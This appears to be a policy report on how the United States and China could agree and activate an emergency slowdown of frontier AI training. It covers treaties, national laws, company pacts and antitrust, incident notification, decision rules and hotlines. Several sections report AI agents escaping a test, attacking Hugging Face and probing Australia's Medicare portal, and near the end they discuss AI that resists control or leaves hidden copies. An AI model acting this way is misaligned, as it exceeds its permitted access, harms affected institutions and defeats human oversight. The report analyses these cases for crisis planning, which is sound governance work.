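| Entry into force | The obligations begin on the date or event that the text names | Yes, or the text can tie it to the emergency |
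| Provisional application | States apply all or part of the treaty before it enters into force | They can agree to it early and start it in the emergency |

Two governments could sign and ratify an agreement in normal times, with the duty to slow down starting only when both give notice. This would complete the slow legal work before a crisis. Both would be bound to the procedure, but neither would have to stop any training until it agreed that the emergency was real.

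Provisional application has worked under pressure. After a chemical attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes on Syria. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to apply it immediately. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, six weeks after the attack and two weeks before the convention formally bound Syria. They could start so soon because the convention, its inspectors and its procedures had existed for years. Syria still hid part of its programme, so a quick start did not guarantee compliance. A state can normally end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join, so it is an insecure basis for anything longer than a few weeks.

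The closest precedent for a freeze between rivals is the Interim Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union stopped adding long-range nuclear missile launchers for five years. They negotiated for two and a half years, and the agreement entered into force more than four months after they signed it. However, their delegations had agreed that both sides would observe it from the day of signature. AI negotiators could also agree to observe a slowdown from signature, although training runs are much harder to count from space than missile launchers were.

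### Approval in Washington and Beijing

An American president can join an international agreement in three ways. The first is a treaty in the constitutional sense, which needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. With all 100 voting, a party that holds 51 seats needs 16 votes from outside the party. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, took ten months from signature to entry into force. The Senate can also refuse consent, as it did in 1999 with the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the United States and China had both signed three years earlier.

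Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 freeze. The president can also act alone if existing law lets him do what the agreement requires. President Obama accepted the Paris climate agreement this way, less than nine months after states adopted it. But a later president can reverse such a decision, and the United States has since left the Paris agreement twice. Opponents of a slowdown might invoke a 1961 law that requires Congress to approve agreements limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way. Whether the law covers a civilian AI model is debatable, and lawyers should settle the question before an emergency.

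CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises Xi. That may be true of tariffs, but on AI the president may be a greater obstacle than Congress, since The Conversation cites polls in which large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans support more regulation. A two-thirds Senate vote would still need many Republicans to support something their own president has attacked.

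In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratifying treaties and important agreements, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, can approve lesser ones. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months. It approved the Paris agreement on 3 September 2016, and Xi and Obama handed over their countries' documents for joining it the same day. Formal approval in Beijing is therefore unlikely to cause much delay once the party leadership has decided. Outsiders can see much less of how the leadership reaches that decision, so American negotiators would find it harder to judge whether a Chinese delegation could get a deal approved.

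### Standby texts

A government that refuses to be bound in advance can still negotiate a standby text, because it consents to the text only when an emergency comes. The difficult part is deciding how many of the terms to settle beforehand.

Negotiators should settle in advance the terms they would bargain over hardest in a crisis, including how the burden falls on each country, how long the first stop lasts, what each side may inspect and what happens if one of them cheats. Rivals would hold out over these terms because each one helps one side at the other's expense. The agreement can leave open what depends on the facts of the emergency, such as which activities stop, which companies the order covers and the exact compute limit. Leaders would then choose from prepared modules and fill in a few figures and dates.

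Leaving a figure blank is harmless only if both sides have agreed on how to count. If the text reads "no training above ___ FLOP" without settling whether the total includes work done after the main training run, officials will almost immediately be arguing about definitions. The Chinese and English wording also needs to be agreed in advance, because both versions would normally have equal legal force and a loose translation could leave the two governments with different obligations.

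An agreement that takes effect on signature, or when the governments exchange diplomatic notes, could be in force the same day. One that needed the US Senate's consent would be useless in an emergency that lasts a few weeks. Each government would therefore have to make sure that its existing law allows it to carry out every module, and keep the orders to its companies ready for signature. The US government may already have some of this power, since the June 2026 order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. But that order covered particular models from one company, and companies might challenge an industry-wide order in court.

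Writing such a text would probably take a year or two. Governments drafted the Chernobyl conventions much faster, but they promised far less. Activating the text might take days. The main risk is that one government declines to sign when an emergency occurs. A new administration could also disown a text its predecessor negotiated, so officials would need to reaffirm it after each change of government.

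### Parallel national laws

Instead of signing an agreement, the two countries could each pass a law that lets its government stop frontier training in an emergency. Neither would have to accept foreign inspectors or trust the other to keep its word. Aviation regulators already have a similar power. *Look to the Skies* describes a failure in November 2026 that led American regulators to stop departures nationwide, without having to negotiate with the airlines first. Over four hours, more than 3,500 planes already in the air landed safely under standing procedures.

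National rules on AI have been less stable. Scholefield and colleagues list several compute thresholds in law or proposed law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26. A California bill would have started at the same threshold as Biden's order, but the governor vetoed it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and matching laws in different countries can diverge just as quickly.

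A law of this kind also allows a government to order a stop without requiring it to, so each government will want the other to act first. One solution is a reciprocity clause, under which a stop order lapses after, say, 72 hours unless the US president certifies that China has issued an equivalent one. The first government to act would then risk losing only three days. To certify this, the president would still need some way of seeing what happens in Chinese data centres.

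Other countries could use access to their markets to influence AI companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members should admit AI products only from companies that accept testing and independent audits. This could make safety practices more uniform over several years, but it would do little in the first weeks of an emergency, because a company can keep training a model it is not yet selling.

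### Political commitments

A political commitment is a promise between governments that has no legal force. Leaders can make one at a single meeting, and most of the agreements between the United States and China about AI are of this kind. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, which The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) treats as a precedent for cooperation on shared dangers. In September 2026 they created the incident channel and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

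These promises are easy to make partly because they leave so much undefined. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining the term. A statement of concern can leave it undefined, but a company can't carry out a stop order that doesn't specify which activities it covers.

A political commitment can nevertheless produce a real pause. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year when talks on a test ban began that autumn. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union then announced that it would resume and exploded a bomb within days, so it had clearly been preparing during the pause. This record is fairly encouraging for a slowdown of a few weeks. However, other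 countries could detect most large nuclear tests from a distance. A secret training run would be harder to notice, so a similar promise about AI would be easier to break.

### The Venice proposal

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the Beijing red lines, met again in Venice in September 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for "emergency preparedness agreements". National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. Once a model passed an early-warning level of capability, its developer might need independent experts to approve its safety case before training further.

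The proposal would settle in advance who reports what and which plan applies, but leave the decision to stop until an emergency. It came at a hopeful time, when several countries were opening safety institutes. The institutes' network started two months later, but its members worked on testing rather than emergency plans. The incident channel of September 2026 came two years after the scientists' meeting and covers part of what they wanted, but the two governments have published no tripwires or contingency plans to go with it. The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on national authorities with power over developers, which many countries had not created.

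### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. Writing in Foreign Affairs in December, Trager (2026) proposes an international body that would set safety standards for governments to put into their own laws. It would certify the countries that comply and identify those that don't. Members would trade advanced chips, cloud computing and the strongest models only with countries that meet the standards. The body would check the laws themselves, which are public, and use data from cloud providers and developers, without sending inspectors into companies.

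The model for an AI body is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Banks are wary of countries on its lists of those with weak controls, so governments have a strong reason to change their laws. The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Trager thinks an AI body could also start within months, and that the United States and China would probably join, particularly if their trading partners did.

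One suggested standard would require countries to ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision, and that somebody can stop the process. If many governments adopted this rule, they would all be able to halt such development during a slowdown, even without an agreement on when to do so.

Sanctions like those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would work poorly in an emergency. The FATF's members meet in full three times a year, and they usually give a country time to correct its laws before listing it. The lists also put the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks, whereas the two countries that matter most in AI are the least dependent on outside approval. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. A threat by the Netherlands or Taiwan to withhold chip supplies would be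 too slow to matter in the first weeks.

### A registry of plans

Mengesha's proposed registry would require less than any of these. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself. Companies and agencies would file if-then plans, which could stay confidential among those who need them, though outsiders could see the scenarios. Staff would look for gaps and conflicting plans, and would revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

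The registry itself would not bind anyone to slow down, and Mengesha recognizes that companies may submit plans they don't intend to follow. He suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing, and having companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. The bond would have to be worth more than the company expects to gain by carrying on, which could be a very large sum in a close race. Companies might also protect their money by choosing triggers that are unlikely to be met.

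A registry of plans may be most useful as preparation for a standby text. A country could build one in perhaps a year without needing any other country's agreement. If the United States and China each had a registry and exchanged even a few plans, negotiators would learn which actions both sides already intended to take.

### Agreements among companies

Companies can move faster than governments. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper on coordinated pausing describes four versions. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. Alaga and Schuett warned that antitrust law could be a serious obstacle, and by 2026 the American companies had encountered it.

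US antitrust law could prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. If a court classified a joint promise to slow AI development as a restriction on output, a safety motive would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable, but that would not commit them to slowing down.

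Holland & Knight cite a 1978 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would produce unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept that as a defence. AI companies that agree to stop racing because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption are trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and prefer structured safety talks.

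Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several current and former officials who think no antitrust exemption is necessary, because the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller agrees that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). They are probably right about most safety work. But the officials cite as their model a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, which Mondaq notes does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Their reassurance is therefore weakest for the kind of agreement that a slowdown needs. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether such an agreement deserves special protection.

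The White House Accord does not solve this. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, describes a 308-word document that uses "should" throughout and has no means of enforcement. The accord covers each company's own controls, so it does not require the companies to agree on pace, and a voluntary accord cannot change the Sherman Act. It could help indirectly. The text says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", and if Congress codified them, it could add a narrow antitrust exemption. The accord's outside auditors could also develop into something like Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor.

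The antitrust problem largely disappears if the government orders the slowdown, because the companies are then obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby the government, so the companies could ask for such an order together. In 1975 Congress gave oil companies a defence against antitrust claims so that they could take part in the International Energy Agency's oil-sharing system. The Defense Production Act offers a comparable defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Officials used the Act to coordinate medical supplies during COVID-19, but the agreement took effect only in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. If an AI slowdown might need this protection, the government should draft the agreement well beforehand.

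Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate first, which would leave out Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Even if such a pact were lawful, it would have the same limits as an American pause without China.

### Duties that already exist

Some international law applies even without a new agreement. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, think the companies' warnings call for urgent legal work. That work could build on existing duties. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Later cases on pollution developed a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm across its borders, including harm by private companies. The Biological Weapons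 Convention, which binds both the United States and China, also requires governments to prevent anyone in their territory from developing such weapons.

These duties could apply to AI agents. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, OpenAI's agents probed Australia's national healthcare system, among other government databases. Once the United States knew, Australia could have argued that it had a duty to make reasonable efforts to stop the probing. But what counts as reasonable is unclear, and the duty does not obviously extend to halting the training of a model that has harmed nobody. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so a ruling against either is unlikely. Existing law gives a government good grounds for demanding information and action, but it does not specify which training run a developer must stop.

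The UN Security Council can impose new duties on states quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it required every state to freeze terrorists' money. If the United States and China had already agreed on a slowdown, a resolution could extend it to other countries within days, unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it.

### The forms compared

The times in this table are rough estimates, based on the historical cases where there is a close one.

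| Form | What states or companies settle now | What remains for the emergency | Time to create | Time to activate | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | Trigger, measures, checks and institutions | Confirming the danger and carrying out the measures | Two years or more, plus months for approval | Hours to days | Nobody signs, or one party blocks or breaks it |
| Standby text | Burden-sharing, definitions and prepared modules | Choosing modules and consenting | A year or two | Days if signature is enough, months if the Senate must consent | A government declines to sign |
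| Parallel national laws | Each government's power to stop its own companies | Deciding to use it at the same time | A year or more | Days | One country repeals its law or waits for the other |
| Political commitment | A principle or a promise to talk | Nearly all the details | One summit, after some preparation | Immediately | Vague terms, or a sudden reversal |
| Venice-style preparedness agreement | Reporting, tripwires and contingency plans | The decision to stop | A year or more | Hours for a warning, longer for a stop | National authorities lack the power to act |
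| Trager's standards body | Safety rules for national law | When to slow down, and for how long | Months | Weeks for a new rule | Little influence over the two leading powers |
| Registry of plans | Each participant's intended response | Carrying out the plans and resolving conflicts | About a year | Hours | Companies ignore their own plans |
| Company agreement | Conditions for pausing | Notifying the others and stopping | Weeks, plus any legal clearance | Hours | Antitrust law, or rivals outside the pact |
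| Existing international law | A general duty to prevent serious harm | What the duty requires in this case | None | Immediate in principle, years in court | Too vague to stop a particular training run |

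## From first warning to decision

The activation times in the table above start when a government knows it has an emergency. Before that, someone has to notice that something is wrong and work out whose AI system is responsible. The government that learns this has to tell the others before they can consult, decide and send orders to developers. In 2026, the early steps took longer than the later ones need to take.

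### Noticing an incident and finding its source

In July, Hugging Face could see the damage, but only OpenAI had the records needed to explain it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

Governments could shorten this delay with a standing search procedure. A victim or the police would send the technical traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses and file names, to every frontier developer. Each developer would have to search its records and answer within a day, which is practical because there are so few frontier developers. In July, this might have cut the delay after the attack from a week to a day or two, if OpenAI had kept the right records and searched them honestly. The procedure would help much less with a model that anyone can download, because the developer has no record of who is running it.

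Rivals may also wrongly suspect each other at first. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent claimed every AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models. The July intrusion is a counterexample. An official who believed Bessent would begin by looking in the wrong country, and a Chinese official could just as easily make the opposite mistake.

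Governments can sometimes act before they know the cause of a problem, as American aviation regulators did in the nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026. Officials had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a rogue AI system but had not ruled out either, according to Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*. The next day, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told a briefing there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Investigators were still looking for the root cause. A large Microsoft outage that had begun a day before the ground stop also turned out to be unrelated to AI.

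The FAA did not have to wait to learn what had gone wrong, because holding planes on the ground was safe whatever the cause. An AI agreement could include a similar first measure, such as disconnecting all test agents from the internet for 24 hours. Governments would need to settle who was responsible only before ordering a longer measure or one that mainly affected one country.

### Telling other governments

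On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of the access 84 days later, on 10 September. These dates do not show how much of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access and how much came after. But the company knew by 20 July that its agents could get out of a test, 52 days before the government received the report.

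A developer may delay reporting a warning sign because the facts are uncertain at first, a report may expose the company to lawsuits, and it may not know which foreign office to call. A government may also delay warning a rival state, because the warning can reveal a weakness in its own networks or how capable its companies' models are.

Some laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports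 go to authorities in the same jurisdiction, so a foreign government would still depend on someone passing the news on.

The starting point of a notification deadline matters more than its length. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event qualifies. A 24-hour deadline that began when a developer confirmed its responsibility would have changed almost nothing in July, because OpenAI took nine days to confirm it. In the Australian case, the news would have come 51 days earlier under such a deadline if OpenAI had known by 20 July, but hardly any earlier if it had found out in September.

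If the duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, the company also has a reason not to look for one. The agreement could instead count the deadline from when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and require it to search its records after any known escape. The first report would then have to be short and tentative. It could give the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the activity is continuing and a person to call, and warn that the facts may change.

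### A time budget

The 2026 incidents did not lead to an international decision, so the time budgets below base consultation and decision on the eight days the EU took in 2022 and the one day the International Energy Agency took in 1991. They also assume one day for notice and one day for the order to developers.

| Assumptions | Detection and attribution | Notice | Consultation and decision | Order to developers | Total | Share spent on detection and attribution |
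|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July's attribution, the EU's pace | 9 days | 1 day | 8 days | 1 day | 19 days | 47% |
| July's attribution, the energy agency's pace | 9 days | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 12 days | 75% |
| One-day search of records after a three-day attack, the energy agency's pace | 4 days | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 7 days | 57% |

Detection and attribution take the most time in every row, though slow consultation takes almost as long in the first. A standby text could save about a week by removing most of the negotiation, and the search procedure would save another five days. In the Australian case, 84 days passed before the affected government was told and could act. A decision at the EU's pace and a one-day order would have brought the total to 93 days.

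Consultation takes longest when officials meet for the first time and ask for different evidence. They can agree beforehand on who attends, what each side must show the other, and how much each may keep secret. Interpreters and technical staff should be on call because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an afternoon warning in one capital arrives in the middle of the night in the other.

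The order to developers should be the quickest step if lawyers have already prepared it. But a company told to shut down its data centres has to be sure that the order came from the government, particularly when AI agents may be forging messages. Governments and developers could exchange codes in advance and name the people who may use them. How quickly a developer can then stop its work is a separate problem.

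### Rules for deciding

A decision rule has to be fast without letting one side abuse it. Suppose that two governments and a technical body each judge correctly four times in five whether a danger is real, and that their errors are independent. The table shows the chance that a slowdown is in force after any government vote the rule provides for.

| Rule | How soon a slowdown can begin | In force if the danger is real | In force after a false alarm | Most likely misuse |
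|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments must agree | After both decide | 64% | 4% | The leader in AI refuses |
| Majority of three governments | After two decide | 90% | 10% | Two allies outvote the third |
| Expert body decides alone | When the experts decide | 80% | 20% | A government influences appointments or withholds evidence |
| Expert body starts it, and it lapses unless both governments confirm | When the experts decide | 51% | 1% | The leader waits for it to lapse |
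| Expert body starts it, and it continues unless both governments vote to end it (reverse veto) | When the experts decide | 77% | 7% | The laggard keeps a false alarm going |

A majority rule looks best here, but it needs a third voter, because with only the United States and China voting, a majority is the same as unanimity. The third voter would be hard to choose, since Washington would not give Russia the deciding vote and Beijing would not give it to Britain.

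The two rules with a vote at the end differ mainly in what happens when governments follow their interests instead of the evidence. If the leader always votes against a slowdown and the laggard always votes for it, a slowdown that needs confirmation will always lapse, while one under a reverse veto will always continue, whether or not the danger was real. The thirty-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lapses unless confirmed, which is probably why a leading state would find it easier to accept. A reverse veto might become acceptable if the slowdown also had a short maximum length, because a laggard could then misuse it for only a few weeks.

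### The WHO in January 2020

Under the WHO's rules, one official, the Director-General, decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern." The Director-General first hears from the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but is not bound by the committee's view and does not need the country's consent.

On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The WHO asked the government for information the next day. The rules give a country 24 hours for a first reply, and China replied on 3 January. By 20 January Chinese officials had confirmed that the disease was spreading between people.

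The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Some members thought it was too early, and the committee complained that it could only advise for or against an emergency, with nothing in between. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare one. When the committee met again on 30 January, it supported a declaration, and he made it the same day. The WHO had counted 581 confirmed cases by 23 January and 7,818 by 30 January. Some of the increase came from more testing, but a week's delay does a lot of harm when the danger grows that fast.

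An independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response in 2021 thought the WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It was more critical of what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited to see what would happen. Governments were free to ignore the recommendations that came with the declaration, so an earlier declaration would not have been enough. An AI alarm would also not be enough if it didn't oblige anyone to act.

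In June 2024 the WHO's member states agreed changes to the rules, which took effect in September 2025. They added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems, and calls for coordinated international action. They did not add the intermediate alert that the committee had wanted. The United States rejected the changes. A higher level may help governments recognise how serious an outbreak is, but it does not help experts who are unsure in the first week. For AI, the staged response discussed earlier would provide an intermediate step for such cases.

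### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The best-known reverse veto comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal lifted UN sanctions, and its negotiators wanted a way to restore them that Russia or China could not block. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a participant in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another participant had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but this would help restore the sanctions.

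Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 and offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides did not reach a deal. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes in favour, but on 19 September it received four, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote on 26 September, so no country had to use a veto either time. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time.

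Iran, Russia and China said the notice was invalid because the three European states had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had failed to keep their own commitments. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. Countries had also disagreed earlier about who could use the mechanism. In August 2020 the United States tried to use it, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and the Council's president took no action.

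The mechanism worked on schedule in 2025, but countries still disagreed about whether the sanctions were binding. The European Union restored its own measures within days, while Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions. Sanctions can still hurt when some countries ignore them, but a slowdown between two countries ends if one of them decides that the notice triggering it was invalid.

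An AI agreement would therefore have to state precisely who may give notice, what the notice must contain and when it takes effect. It should not make notice depend on an earlier procedure that a government can claim its rival skipped. In the Iran case, the sanctions came back thirty days after notice, which left time to bargain. But an emergency slowdown would have to begin as soon as notice was given, and the governments could vote while it was in force.

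### The American-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have so far agreed only on how to warn each other, the step that comes before any of these rules. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that it left out export controls on chips.

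Five days later, a White House fact sheet on Xi's visit announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred abbreviation for super intelligence. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same channel but called the subject AI. The fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, as writing soon afterwards that the wider dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

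In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff the channel on each side. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

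The leaders did not publicly answer any of this when they met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reported in 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, Xi wanted more contact and coordination to prevent security risks from AI, and Trump wanted to expand cooperation on it. Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) saw little new in that account and noted that Washington had not yet issued its own. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. At a separate meeting with Trump and Putin, Xi called for the three powers to set up mechanisms for communicating in a crisis. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said the United States and China could work together on safeguards,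 but added, "Whoever wins SI wins".

None of these accounts names an office in either capital or gives a date when the channel will open. Each government has several candidates. The US Treasury led the talks but does not respond to computer intrusions. China's national computer emergency team helped write the country's AI safety framework but may lack the standing to speak for the leadership. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials would also have to know whether to use this channel or the military crisis communications that the two countries are still working on.

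### What earlier hotlines settled

The United States and the Soviet Union created the hotline between Washington and Moscow in response to the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. They signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried typed text because leaders speaking through interpreters could easily misunderstand each other. Each side wrote in its own language. The memorandum made each government responsible for keeping its end working and delivering messages promptly to its leader.

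The memorandum did not define an emergency, which suggests the AI channel could also open without a definition of an incident. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft near the fighting were going to help the USS Liberty, a ship that Israel had attacked. He could judge for himself that the Soviets might misread the flights. But leaving the decision to leaders works only for messages they want to send. In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, so they had to specify which accidents counted. An AI notification duty would need a similar list, which could start with a few clear cases, such as AI agents operating without permission on the other country's networks.

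Getting someone to answer has been a bigger problem between Washington and Beijing than agreeing on definitions. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States said was a mistake. President Clinton could not speak to President Jiang Zemin for about a week. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. Kurt Campbell, then a White House official, said in 2021 that calls on an existing hotline had rung in an empty room for hours. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

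The main obstacles in these cases were political rather than technical. Chinese officials may have needed instructions from their leaders before they could say anything, and in 2023 Beijing said openly that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. An AI channel would be more reliable if duty officers on both sides had standing permission to confirm receipt of a warning and exchange technical facts without discussing blame. The warning would then arrive even if leaders refused to talk to each other.

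### How ready governments are

The fullest recent comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Chinese researchers wrote it, and a Cambridge academic co-led the programme behind it. It rates 24 countries using public evidence up to the end of August 2026.

| Arrangement | Countries where it is relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
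| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing what happened | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification, shared case studies and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies | 6 of 24 |

The countries are best prepared to watch for danger and worst prepared to trace it and tell others, which were the steps that took so long in 2026. The figures are rough because a country can keep its crisis plans secret and a published plan may not work. The survey also leaves out military AI.

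China has gone further than most countries in naming AI in its general emergency plans. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September divide incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues think preparation for catastrophic risk remains underdeveloped, because most existing rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once set thresholds are reached.

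Britain's method of planning for emergencies can leave AI out. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the country's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away or with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The assessment also treats AI mostly as something that makes other risks worse over time. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and for the first time had a team look for weaknesses in them. Assessing capabilities suits AI better, because officials can ask who would switch off a runaway model without estimating when one will appear.

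Mengesha and colleagues tried this in a small pilot. They listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency without special preparation, but they did much worse in scenarios where people lost control of an AI system. In one such scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. The researchers rated each capability themselves, at most twice, and they treat the results as illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose.

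Plans for a loss of control come mostly from researchers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists several, including two from the RAND research institute and a playbook from Apollo Research, and adds its own framework. Under this framework, if systems accidentally interact in harmful ways, automatic circuit breakers should cut them off and allow a quick restart. If an AI deliberately resists control, officials should authorise a series of stronger measures, from isolating systems to shutting down networks or power supplies. They should also remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, because hidden copies of the AI could start again.

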